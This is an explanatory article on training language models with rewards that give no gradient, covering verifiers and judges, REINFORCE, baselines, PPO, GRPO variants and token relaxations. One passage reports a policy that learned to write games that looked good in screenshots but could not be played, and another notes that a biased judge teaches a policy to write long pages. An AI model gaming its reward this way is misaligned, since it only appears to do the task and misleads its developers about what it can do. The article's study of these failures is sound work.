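# Training language models on rewards that cannot be differentiated

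## Why can some rewards not be differentiated?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the network to predict the next token of existing text. Many then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes outputs, a program or a person gives each one a score, called the reward, and the trainer adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

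Neural networks usually learn by following gradients. A gradient gives, for each weight, how fast some quantity would change if that weight changed slightly. In next-token prediction, the trainer can compute the gradient exactly because every step from the weights to the prediction error is a smooth formula, so software can work backward through the steps with the chain rule. Many rewards can't be differentiated this way. A program that inspects a web page, or a second language model that grades an essay, gives the trainer a number but no information about how it would change with the weights. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the common cases: a correctness score for a final answer, a human preference about a complete response, and a pass or fail from a suite of code tests.

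The policy is the language model under training, treated as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. A rollout is one complete output that the trainer samples from the policy and scores. The reward typically arrives only at the end of the rollout, as Yang and colleagues note, so an output of a thousand tokens receives a single number. A black-box reward is a scoring procedure that returns a number for an output but no gradient. It may use a check, which is a coded test such as a parser, a string match or a unit test, or a judge, which is a language model that the trainer prompts to score another model's output. Either one is a verifier when it accepts or rejects an output.

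### A web page and its reward

Suppose the prompt asks for a small web page for a bakery. The policy writes the page in HTML, the markup language of the web, and the trainer scores it by this rule:

- If the page does not have exactly one main heading, the reward is 0.
- Otherwise the page earns 0.2 if every image has alt text (a written description for people who cannot see the image), another 0.2 if it has at most 200 words, and 0.6 × *s*/10, where *s* is a judge's score out of 10 for the design.

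In one line, with *g*, *a* and *w* equal to 1 when the page passes the heading, alt-text and word-count checks and 0 when it fails them:

*R* = *g* × (0.2*a* + 0.2*w* + 0.6*s*/10)

Here are two pages that the policy might write.

| | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| Main headings | 1 | 2 |
| Images with alt text | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Words | 214 | 150 |
| Judge's score | 7 | 9 |
| Reward | 0.2 + 0 + 0.42 = 0.62 | 0 |

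Page B is better in every other respect, but its reward is 0 because both the shop's name and its slogan are tagged as main headings (`h1`). Tagging the slogan as a subheading (`h2`) would change two characters, one in the opening tag and one in the closing tag, and raise the reward to 0.94.

This rule is simpler than the ones in use but has the same structure. In *WebVibe*, Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026) train a model to write interactive websites, using the reward *g* × (0.5*F* + 0.5*V*). Here *g* is 1 only if the code is complete, starts without errors and shows something on the screen. *F* is the share of navigation and widget tests that the site passes when an automated browser clicks through it, and *V* is a judge's rating of how closely the site resembles the reference screenshots. In *WebGen-R1*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 0 to any site that fails a set of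 format checks or does not build. A site that does build gets a judge's score from 0 to 5 for its screenshots, plus weighted bonuses for running without errors and for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. They note that a minor syntax error can take a site from a high reward to zero.

Checks and judges also make mistakes. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, as when the alt-text check passes an image whose description is only "photo". A false negative is a correct output that the verifier rejects. For example, a word counter might include the page's hidden code and fail a page of 190 words. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects.

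*CogEvol* (CogEvol Team, 2026), a report on a family of models that write slides and interactive teaching pages, describes both kinds of mistake. While the team was collecting training data, a strict format check rejected 28 of 120 candidate slides, but 26 of those were usable once a program had tidied their formatting. If the 118 usable slides count as right outputs, the check had a false negative rate of 26/118, or 22%. Another check recognized a page's controls only by slider-style names, so it failed working simulations that used menus or checkboxes; the team later readmitted 4,412 such pages. (The report calls these cases false positives because it counts a detected fault as the positive result.) Accepting bad outputs did more harm. An early version of the reward relied on screenshots, and a policy trained on it learned to write games that looked good but could not be played. When the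 team scored that model again with a reward that included operating the controls in a browser, its games averaged 18.8 out of 100, while those of a model trained on the corrected reward averaged 57.6.

### Where the gradient stops

Training on the web-page reward as if it were an ordinary prediction error would require the derivative of *R* with respect to each weight. The weights affect the reward through the token probabilities, the tokens, the HTML string, the parsed page, and finally the checks and the judge. Backpropagation works through these steps in reverse, starting from the reward.

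On page A, the last step has a simple derivative, since the reward rises by 0.06 for each extra point from the judge. The step before it is the judge itself, a large model on another company's servers. The trainer sends the page over an API, a connection through which one program calls another, and gets back a score of 7. Calculating how that score depends on each part of the page would require the judge's weights and the intermediate values of its calculation, which the provider doesn't share. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models*, part of the documentation for Amazon's Bedrock service, describes a similarly limited interface. A reward function returns an identifier for each rollout, an overall score such as 0.85, and a list of named metrics with their values, but the format has no field for a gradient.

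The checks can be inspected, and they fail for a different reason. With a limit of 200 words, *w* is 1 up to 200 and 0 beyond it. If the word count could vary continuously, the derivative of *w* would be zero everywhere except at the limit, where *w* jumps and has no derivative. Blondel and Roulet show in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) that the same holds for comparisons in general, because "greater than", "less than", "equal" and "not equal" are all combinations of one step function. They call such derivatives uninformative. Software for automatic differentiation may well return this correct zero without raising an error, but the zero is the same for a page that is 14 words too long as for one that is thousands too long.

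An if-then rule can also zero out derivatives that would otherwise be usable. On page A, each extra point from the judge for design adds 0.06 to the reward. On page B, the heading check sets *g* to 0, which removes the whole bracket, so the derivative with respect to the judge's score is also 0. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), a paper on simulations of many interacting individuals, explains that when a program runs one branch of an if-else statement, the derivative with respect to the other branch is exactly zero. The slope of *g* doesn't help either, because *g* is 1 for exactly one heading and 0 for any other number, so at two headings the slope doesn't show that removing one would help.

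The heading count comes from a parser, a program that turns the HTML string into a tree of elements, with headings and images nested inside sections. The parser has no derivative, because a derivative describes what happens when the input moves by a very small amount, and a string cannot do that. No string lies one hundredth of the way from `h1` to `h2`, for example. Strings that differ by one character can also produce very different trees. If the policy leaves out the quotation mark that closes an image's alt text, a browser treats everything up to the next quotation mark as part of the description, including any headings. CogEvol reports an extreme case with slides, which its models write in JSON, a structured text format. An off-the-shelf model produced valid JSON for 118 of 120 slides, but none rendered under the strict rules because the model used its own field names. After a program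 normalized the output, 118 rendered.

Before there is a string to parse, the software has to choose the tokens. For each position the policy computes a number *z* for every token in its vocabulary and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula, which Yang and colleagues write as

π(*v*) = exp(*z*ᵥ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ/τ)

where π(*v*) is the probability of token *v*, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ, the temperature, sets how evenly the probability spreads. Everything up to this point is smooth in the weights. Then the software draws one token at random, and the smoothness ends. Suppose that at the slogan on page B the policy gives `h2` a probability of 0.70 and `h1` a probability of 0.30, treating each as a single token. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks `h2` if the number is below 0.70. It draws 0.82, so the page gets `h1`. Now let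 a small change in the weights raise the probability of `h2` to 0.71. With the same random number the page still gets `h1`, and it will do so until the probability passes 0.82. For a fixed draw, the sampled token is one more step function: flat, with a jump.

These obstacles occur in sequence between the model's weights and the reward. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives along this path, so one zero or missing derivative is enough to lose the gradient. A trainer who runs a judge locally can differentiate the judge's internal calculations, but the tokens it reads still don't change with small changes in the weights of the model being trained. The probability of each rollout does change, so policy gradients start from that probability.

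### Non-differentiable, inaccessible, stochastic

Writers on this subject often treat "non-differentiable" and "black-box" as synonyms, which is an old confusion. *Derivative-free optimization methods* (Larson, Menickelly and Wild, 2019) surveys methods that use only a function's values, and cautions that most of them assume the function has derivatives that the optimizer cannot access. It quotes the organizers of a 1970s workshop on "Nondifferentiable Optimization", who had come to regard that title as misleading because it suggested optimization without derivatives. The survey also treats deterministic functions separately from stochastic ones.

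A reward can have any of three distinct properties, each of which can occur without the others. It is non-differentiable if no useful derivative exists. It is inaccessible if a derivative exists inside a hosted model but the provider does not return it. It is stochastic if the same output can get different scores on different occasions.

| Reward | Non-differentiable | Inaccessible | Stochastic |
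|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count check on the trainer's own machine | yes | no | no |
| Reward model behind an API, with repeatable scores | no | yes | no |
| Reward model on the trainer's own machine, with dropout left on | no | no | yes |
| Hosted judge that writes its score as text | yes | yes | usually |

A reward model, in the first of the two middle rows, is a network that developers train on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes. Its last layer outputs the score directly as a number instead of writing out a grade. That number is a smooth function of the vectors into which the network converts the page's tokens, so it has a derivative with respect to those vectors. A provider who hosts the model can compute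 the derivative, as can a customer who obtains the weights, but a customer who sees only the score cannot. Dropout, in the next row, is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units on each pass. If the trainer leaves it on while scoring, the same page gets a slightly different score each time, but each score still has a gradient.

A hosted judge like the one in the web-page example usually has all three properties. It outputs its grade as a token, such as "7" or "8", so it makes a discrete choice, as the policy does. The provider returns only the text. Repeating the request may also produce a different grade, for reasons covered in a later section.

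A trainer can get access to a judge's internal derivatives by running an open-weight judge locally, and can reduce randomness by scoring the same page several times and averaging. Neither helps with the word limit, because the trainer can already read all of its source code and its answer never varies. In practice, trainers often don't use derivatives even when they are available. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward system that downloads reward models from a public repository and writes its own coded verifiers, and compares it with GPT-5 as a judge. The downloaded models could in principle have supplied gradients with respect to their input vectors, but the training method, a form of policy gradient, used only the score from each.

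### Why trainers use these rewards anyway

Such rewards measure what the trainer wants to know. Whether a page opens or a program passes its tests is a yes-or-no fact, and a smooth substitute would measure something else. Scoring answers is also easier for the trainer than demonstrating them, because the trainer needs only a way to recognize a good answer, not an example to copy. Where a scoring rule would be hard to write, a judge can score the answer instead. Ackermann and colleagues give the examples of a mathematical proof and an answer that can be written in many equivalent forms. The CogEvol team likewise splits its slide reward between rules and a judge. Geometric rules on matters such as overlapping elements and overflowing tables make up 0.4 of the weight, and a judge that rates the content of the rendered slide makes up the other 0.6.

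On Amazon's Bedrock service, a customer supplies the reward as a Lambda function, a small program that Amazon's cloud runs on request. AWS recommends that the function use rules to grade objective tasks such as code and mathematics, and call a hosted model to grade subjective ones such as following instructions. For Amazon's own Nova models, according to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, a customer can instead pick a judge model and write its grading instructions in a web console, which turns these choices into a Lambda function. The training job therefore receives its scores from a Lambda function whether a rule or a model produced them.

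Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service that offers a string check that returns 0 or 1, a grader that runs the customer's own Python code, and a grader that prompts a model for a numeric score. Microsoft calls model graders "flexible but nondeterministic" and recommends code graders where the score must be repeatable. Another option combines several graders in an arithmetic formula. The web-page reward would fit this option directly, using three Python graders for headings, alt text and length, a model grader for the design, and the expression `gate * (0.2*alt + 0.2*words + 0.06*judge)`. The service evaluates the formula but never differentiates it, so the formula can also include `floor`, which rounds a number down and is therefore flat almost everywhere.

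OpenAI has offered nearly the same set of graders but is withdrawing them. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations new to its fine-tuning service have been unable to start training jobs since May 7, 2026, and existing customers lose that option on January 6, 2027. OpenAI's *Graders* still has useful design advice. It recommends a smooth score, which changes gradually as answers improve, over a pass-or-fail one. "Smooth" here means only that the score has many levels. A reward with a hundred levels gives the trainer no more of a gradient than a reward with two, but the extra levels help the trainer compare answers. If a trainer samples several pages for one prompt, the full web-page rule can separate a page scoring 0.62 from one scoring 0.82, while the heading check alone would give both a 1.

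## How can a model learn from a score that has no gradient?

Policy gradient methods follow the gradient of the average reward over everything the policy might write. This average varies smoothly with the weights because the probability of each possible output does. A small change in the weights rarely alters a sampled output, but it does change how likely the policy is to write it.

### The derivation

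Fix one prompt. Let θ stand for the weights, π(*y*) for the probability that the policy writes output *y*, and *R*(*y*) for that output's reward. The expected reward is

*M*(θ) = Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*)

where the sum runs over every possible output. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights. The reward of a particular output is a fixed number, so only the probability has a gradient:

∇*M* = Σ *R*(*y*) ∇π(*y*)

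This sum is exact but far too long to compute. Even ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10⁴⁰ sentences. The trainer can only sample outputs, so the sum has to become an average over samples. By the chain rule, ∇log π(*y*) = ∇π(*y*)/π(*y*). Rearranging gives the log-derivative identity, ∇π(*y*) = π(*y*) ∇log π(*y*), and substituting it gives

∇*M* = Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*) = E[*R*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*)]

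where E[…] means the average over outputs that the policy samples. To estimate the gradient, the trainer samples an output, gets its reward, and multiplies that number by ∇log π(*y*). The estimate is unbiased: any one may be far off, but their average is exactly ∇*M*.

The trainer differentiates only the log-probability of the output. This is the sum of the log-probabilities of the output's tokens, each computed with a softmax, so software can compute its gradient by backpropagation, as in next-token prediction. The update is the one that would train the model to predict its own output, multiplied by that output's reward.

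On page B, for example, the software drew `h1` for the slogan, although `h2` had a probability of 0.70. At a temperature of 1, the derivative of the log-probability of `h1` is 0.70 with respect to its own *z* and −0.70 with respect to the *z* of `h2`. These derivatives exist regardless of what the parser and the judge do afterward.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved this result for networks with random units and named the family of methods REINFORCE. He also covered networks that make a series of random choices and receive a single reward at the end, as a language model does. His proof assumes that the weights don't affect the reward once the output is fixed. If a policy judges its own output, the weights affect the reward directly, and the formula omits that effect.

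In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) used REINFORCE to train small text-generation networks directly on BLEU and ROUGE, two non-differentiable metrics that score a translation or a summary by the short word sequences it shares with a reference text. Plain REINFORCE never converged in a reasonable time when it started from random weights, because a random policy almost never writes anything worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues therefore trained the network on next-word prediction first, then switched to REINFORCE a few words at a time, starting at the end of each sentence and working backward. This raised BLEU on German-to-English translation from 17.74 with next-word prediction alone to 20.73.

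### Two pages and one weight

Suppose the policy can write only two pages for the bakery, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. A single weight θ, the logit, sets the probability of the good page as *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and *p* is currently 0.25. The expected reward is *p*, and its derivative with respect to θ is *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.1875. The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − *p* = 0.75 for the good page and −*p* = −0.25 for the bad one.

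A rollout of the good page gives the estimate 1 × 0.75 = 0.75, and a rollout of the bad page gives 0. The average is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which matches the derivation. But single estimates are poor because, on average, three rollouts in four leave the policy unchanged and the fourth gives a step four times too large. The variance of the estimates (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.105, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.32, well above the gradient.

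Trainers reduce this variance by subtracting a baseline *b* from the reward. The difference *R* − *b* is the advantage. Subtracting *b* doesn't change the average, because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero:

E[*b* ∇log π(*y*)] = *b* Σ π(*y*) ∇log π(*y*) = *b* Σ ∇π(*y*) = *b* ∇1 = 0

The first step moves the baseline *b* outside the average, so *b* must not depend on the output. In Williams's version of this condition, *b* must not be computed from the current output or reward.

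| | Good page | Bad page | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.75 | | |
| Derivative of log-probability | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Estimate without a baseline | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.105 |
| Estimate with baseline 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |
| Estimate with baseline 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 |

Using the mean reward of 0.25 as the baseline cuts the variance by more than half. The bad page now has an advantage of −0.25, so writing it produces a small step in favor of the good page. The baseline helps more when all rewards are positive. Without it, every page the policy writes would then become more likely, including the bad one, and Williams points out that such a policy can eventually settle on the worse output.

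In the last row, a baseline of 0.75 removes the variance entirely. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the mean reward as the baseline with the least variance, but this holds in general only if the squared length of ∇log π(*y*) is uncorrelated with the reward. In the example, the good page has both the higher reward and the longer gradient. If *p* were 0.75, using the mean as the baseline would even raise the variance, from 0.012 to 0.047. Williams knew that the best baseline was a different quantity that is harder to estimate, and reported that simulations had found only a slight gain in speed from using it. Most methods still use some estimate of the mean.

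### What happens when the score is noisy

Now suppose the judge is unsteady, and the trainer receives *R*(*y*) + ε, where ε is a random error. Assume that the error averages zero for each output, which in symbols is E[ε | *y*] = 0. The extra term in the estimate is ε ∇log π(*y*). For a given output, ∇log π(*y*) is fixed, so the average of the extra term is

E[ε ∇log π(*y*)] = E[ E[ε | *y*] ∇log π(*y*) ] = 0

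The estimator is still unbiased, and the trainer does not need to know which scores were wrong. Williams's original theorem covers this case because it allows the reward for a given output to be random.

The noise does add variance. For a single weight, if the error has the same standard deviation σ for every output, the added variance is σ² times the average squared derivative of the log-probability. Suppose a coin toss raises or lowers each page's score by 0.5, so that σ = 0.5. The average squared derivative is 0.1875, so the added variance is 0.25 × 0.1875 = 0.047. With a baseline of 0.25, this doubles the variance from 0.047 to 0.094, and the trainer needs twice as many rollouts for the same precision. Without a baseline, the variance rises from 0.105 to 0.152. No baseline can remove the added 0.047, so the variance with a baseline of 0.75 rises from zero to 0.047.

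The proof requires the judge's error to average to zero for each output separately. Suppose a judge scores long pages 0.1 too high and short pages 0.1 too low. Its errors may cancel over the whole run, but the policy follows the gradient of the judge's average score, so it learns to write long pages. An error that is the same for every page is harmless because it only shifts the baseline.

Limits on the score also break the condition that errors average zero. On a scale from 0 to 10, a judge cannot score a page too high if it deserves a 10, so random errors pull that page's average score down. A pass-or-fail verifier is the extreme case, because it can only take reward away from a right output and only add reward to a wrong one, so its errors never average zero for either. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives the average reward as one minus the false negative rate for a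 right output and as the false positive rate for a wrong one. A later section covers how this affects learning.

The judge's error ε averages out only if the update is proportional to the score. Suppose a page deserves 0.4, the error is +0.2 or −0.2 with equal chance, and the trainer counts any score above 0.5 as a pass. The page passes half the time, though it should always fail. The baseline can also introduce noise. If a judge grades four pages in one request and marks three of them down because the other is excellent, a baseline computed from those three scores depends on the excellent page.

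Finally, the rollouts must come from the policy that the trainer is differentiating. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, explain that this often fails in practice because one program generates the text and another computes the gradients, and the two can assign different probabilities to a token even with identical weights. The trainer can correct for this by multiplying each estimate by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities for the whole output. That ratio is a product over tokens, so if each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely in one program than in the other, the ratio is about 21,000, and a few rollouts dominate the batch. Using a separate ratio for each token avoids such extremes but gives the gradient of an approximation to the expected reward.

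### Four ways to set the advantage

Methods for language models differ mainly in where the baseline comes from and whether they rescale the result.

**Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)** trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the text so far. Write *V*ₜ for its prediction just before token *t*, and *r*ₜ for the reward at that token, which is zero until the last one. PPO usually computes the advantage by generalized advantage estimation. With no discounting of later rewards, the formula is

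*A*ₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = *r*ₜ + *V*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the change in prediction at that token remains. At λ = 1, the predictions in between cancel, leaving *R* − *V*ₜ, the reward minus a baseline. Suppose the value model predicts 0.50 for page B until the second `h1` appears and 0.05 from then on. With λ = 0, that tag gets −0.45 and nearly every other token gets 0. With λ = 1, every token up to and including the tag gets −0.50 and the later ones get −0.05. A low λ targets the penalty more precisely and reduces variance, but it introduces bias whenever the value model is wrong.

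PPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the software sampled it. For each token, PPO maximizes

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*)

Here ε is a small constant, unrelated to the error above, and clip replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. At the first step ρ is 1 and its gradient is ∇log π, so the update is an ordinary policy gradient. Later steps reuse the same rollouts. With ε = 0.2, a token that started at a probability of 0.30 and has a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.36. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, says clipping is meant to remove the incentive to move the ratio any further.

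**Leave-one-out REINFORCE** (RLOO) needs no value model. The trainer samples *G* rollouts for the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each one's baseline:

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − (sum of the other rewards)/(*G* − 1)

The baseline doesn't involve rollout *i*, so the estimate is exactly unbiased. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that this estimator suits language models better than PPO does. They reasoned that pretraining already concentrates the probability on a few tokens at each step, so variance is a smaller problem than in robotics or games, and reducing it doesn't justify adding bias. In their PPO experiments, the reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it made little difference.

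**Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)**, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also samples a group, but it subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation)

GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. The original version keeps PPO's clipping, adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and divides each rollout's contribution by its length. According to *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO drops the value model because that model is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. With 64 rollouts per question, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

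**Dr. GRPO**, short for "GRPO Done Right", removes the division by the standard deviation and the division by length:

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − mean

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* after noticing that GRPO's division by answer length reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers. If two wrong answers have the same advantage, and one has 500 tokens and the other 2,000, each token of the longer one gets a quarter of the penalty. In their experiments, answers under GRPO kept growing even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's formula, as they write it, doesn't include it.

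The table applies each rule to four versions of the bakery page. The PPO column shows the first token's advantage, assuming λ = 1 and a value model that predicts 0.50 for this prompt. The group's mean is 0.595 and its standard deviation is 0.362.

| Page | Reward | PPO | Leave-one-out | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.069 |
| B | 0 | −0.500 | −0.793 | −0.595 | −1.643 |
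| A, cut to 200 words | 0.82 | 0.320 | 0.300 | 0.225 | 0.621 |
| B, slogan as `h2` | 0.94 | 0.440 | 0.460 | 0.345 | 0.953 |

Each Dr. GRPO value is three quarters of the leave-one-out value. The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the output, but the effect is small. On average, the other rewards in the mean don't change the gradient, while the rollout's own reward cancels 1/*G* of it, so the expected estimate is (1 − 1/*G*)∇*M*. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a paper on training models to write GPU code, derives this shrinkage and removes it by excluding the rollout's own reward from the mean. Han and Hu regard the two methods as practically equivalent because adjusting the learning rate can compensate for a constant factor.

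GRPO and its variants are the most widely used methods in 2026, at least in published work on rewards from automatic checks. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call GRPO the "workhorse" of this kind of training and count GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO among the most popular methods for training language models to reason. DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all the same. Leave-one-out REINFORCE, a standard point of comparison, is nearly the same method as Dr. GRPO.

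PPO is still used where rewards depend heavily on what has happened so far. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train models for long conversations in which each side has a private goal. By the fifth turn, one conversation may be a negotiation and another may have broken down, so a single group average is a poor baseline for both. A value model can estimate a separate baseline for each. Ahmadian and colleagues tested single responses with one reward at the end, so the two papers' conclusions don't really conflict.

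### Why dividing by the standard deviation introduces bias

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, including the rollout's own reward. *ViRA* (2026) identifies this as the source of the bias. Dividing every advantage by the same constant would be harmless, but an unusual reward increases the standard deviation and so reduces the size of its own advantage. In a group of four, no GRPO advantage can be below −√3, or about −1.73, and page B is already at −1.64. If page B's reward fell from 0 to −10, its advantage would only reach −1.73.

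On average, GRPO follows the gradient of a nonlinear transformation of the reward, in which extreme scores count for less than they should. With many reward levels, this can change the direction in which the policy moves. With only two levels, the direction on each prompt stays correct because any transformation of two values can be written as a linear one, but the step size is wrong by a varying factor.

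Bay and Yearick give an exact formula for the average GRPO update when one logit controls the chance *p* of a reward of 1:

E[update] = (1/*G*) Σ C(*G*, *k*) *pᵏ*(1 − *p*)^(*G*−*k*) √(*k*(*G* − *k*))

Here *k* is the number of successful rollouts, the sum runs from 1 to *G* − 1, and C(*G*, *k*) counts the ways to choose *k* rollouts out of *G*. For the two-page example with groups of four, the result is 0.308, while the true gradient is 0.1875. The ratio of the two depends on both the prompt and the group size:

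| Group size | Ratio at *p* = 0.25 | Ratio at *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.65 | 1.71 |
| 8 | 2.03 | 2.47 |
| Very large | 2.31 | 4.59 |

A single learning rate cannot correct for this when the prompts in a batch differ in difficulty. Larger groups don't help either. They give a more accurate estimate of the standard deviation, but the true standard deviation also differs from prompt to prompt, so the ratios spread further apart.

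Researchers disagree about whether dividing by the standard deviation is a defect. Liu and colleagues call it a difficulty bias, because it gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always passes or fails. They note that reinforcement learning more commonly normalizes across a whole batch, which gives every prompt the same divisor. Ge, Yin and colleagues, in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as an adaptive step size. They show that the variance of the rewards within a prompt estimates the local curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes, so dividing by the standard deviation takes larger steps where the gradient changes more slowly. They prove that this converges faster than REINFORCE without the division, assuming that the gradients of different prompts are roughly orthogonal. Both positions can be correct, since an estimator can be biased for the average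 reward and still reach a good policy sooner. The division also changes how much noise in a judge's scores affects training, which a later section covers.

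## Can the missing gradient be restored?

A policy gradient uses only the value of the reward, not its gradient. Other methods try to recover the gradient by replacing the random choice of each token with a smooth approximation, called a relaxation. The trainer can then backpropagate from the score through the text to the weights, and can learn from a single output how each of its tokens should change. But a relaxation makes only the token choice differentiable. The scorer must also have a usable gradient, which rules out many of the rewards that trainers care about.

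### Blending the tokens

The relaxation starts from another way of sampling a token. The Gumbel-max trick adds random noise to the log-probability of every token and picks the token with the largest total:

sampled token = the *i* with the largest log πᵢ + *g*ᵢ, where *g*ᵢ = −log(−log *u*ᵢ)

Each *u*ᵢ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. This picks each token with exactly its probability πᵢ, and the noise doesn't depend on the weights. The only step without a useful derivative is picking the largest total. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced that step with a softmax:

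*y*ᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + *g*ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + *g*ⱼ)/τ)

The result is a blend of tokens with weights *y*ᵢ that add up to 1. The temperature τ, which is separate from the sampling temperature, sets how closely the blend resembles a single token. A network converts each token into a vector, called its embedding. The reward model takes the weighted average of these embeddings as input, and so does the policy when it generates the next token. This average varies smoothly with the weights.

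Suppose the policy is finishing the bakery's slogan, "Our bread is …", and has three candidate words. A toy reward model converts each word into a number *e*, the strength of the praise, and scores it as *f* = 1 − (*e* − 1)², which favors moderate praise.

| Word | π | *e* | Score | log π + *g* | Blend at τ = 1 | Blend at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| edible | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.693 + 0.3 = −0.393 | 0.435 | 0.896 |
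| fresh | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | −1.204 + 0.1 = −1.104 | 0.214 | 0.001 |
| divine | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | −1.609 + 1.0 = −0.609 | 0.351 | 0.103 |

"Edible" has the largest total, so an ordinary sampler would output it and get a reward of 0. At τ = 1 the blend has *e* = 0.92 and scores 0.99, because two bad words average to something close to the good one. At τ = 0.1 the blend is mostly "edible" and scores 0.37. Real reward models have a similar problem. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that blended embeddings are unlike anything the reward model was trained on.

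### Real tokens forward, smooth gradients backward

The straight-through estimator avoids scoring blends of tokens. In the forward pass, the software picks a real token and the reward model scores it. In the backward pass, the software differentiates as if the token were the smooth probabilities. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and calls the estimator clearly biased.

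Write *D* for the sampled token as a list of zeros with a single 1, and *z* for the numbers that the policy feeds into its softmax. In the notation of Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, the estimate is

(∂*f*/∂*D*) × (dπ/d*z*)

The Gumbel version replaces π with the blend *y*. Programmers implement it by passing on *D* + *y* − stop(*y*), where the software treats stop(*y*) as a constant. The two copies of *y* cancel in the forward pass, and only the first has a gradient in the backward pass.

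With three words, the exact gradient of the expected score is easy to compute and compare with the average of the plain straight-through estimate:

| Word | Exact gradient | Straight-through average |
|---|---|---|
| edible | −0.150 | −0.210 |
| fresh | 0.210 | 0.054 |
| divine | −0.060 | 0.156 |

The estimator would make "divine" more likely, and faster than "fresh", even though "divine" scores 0. This happens because it extrapolates in a straight line. When the policy samples "edible", the slope of the score is 2, which predicts a score of 2 for "fresh" and 4 for "divine". Samples of "divine" have the opposite effect, but they are rarer.

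If the score were linear in *e*, the prediction would be right and the average would match the exact gradient. A refinement called ReinMax averages the slopes at both ends of each pair of words. This removes the bias for a quadratic score like this one, but the estimates vary more. In a small generative model that Wang and Bui trained, the standard deviation of the estimates was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through. They propose variants that reduce this variation.

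### What the temperature trades

The two-page example from the previous section shows how the temperature τ affects a relaxed gradient. The good page had a probability of 0.25, and the true gradient was 0.1875. Suppose a scorer could score a blend of the two pages, with a reward equal to the good page's share, *y*. Each draw of noise then gives the gradient estimate *y*(1 − *y*)/τ.

| Method | Mean estimate | Variance |
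|---|---|---|
| Relaxation, τ = 2 | 0.102 | 0.0006 |
| Relaxation, τ = 1 | 0.148 | 0.006 |
| Relaxation, τ = 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.030 |
| Relaxation, τ = 0.1 | 0.187 | 0.277 |
| Policy gradient, baseline 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |

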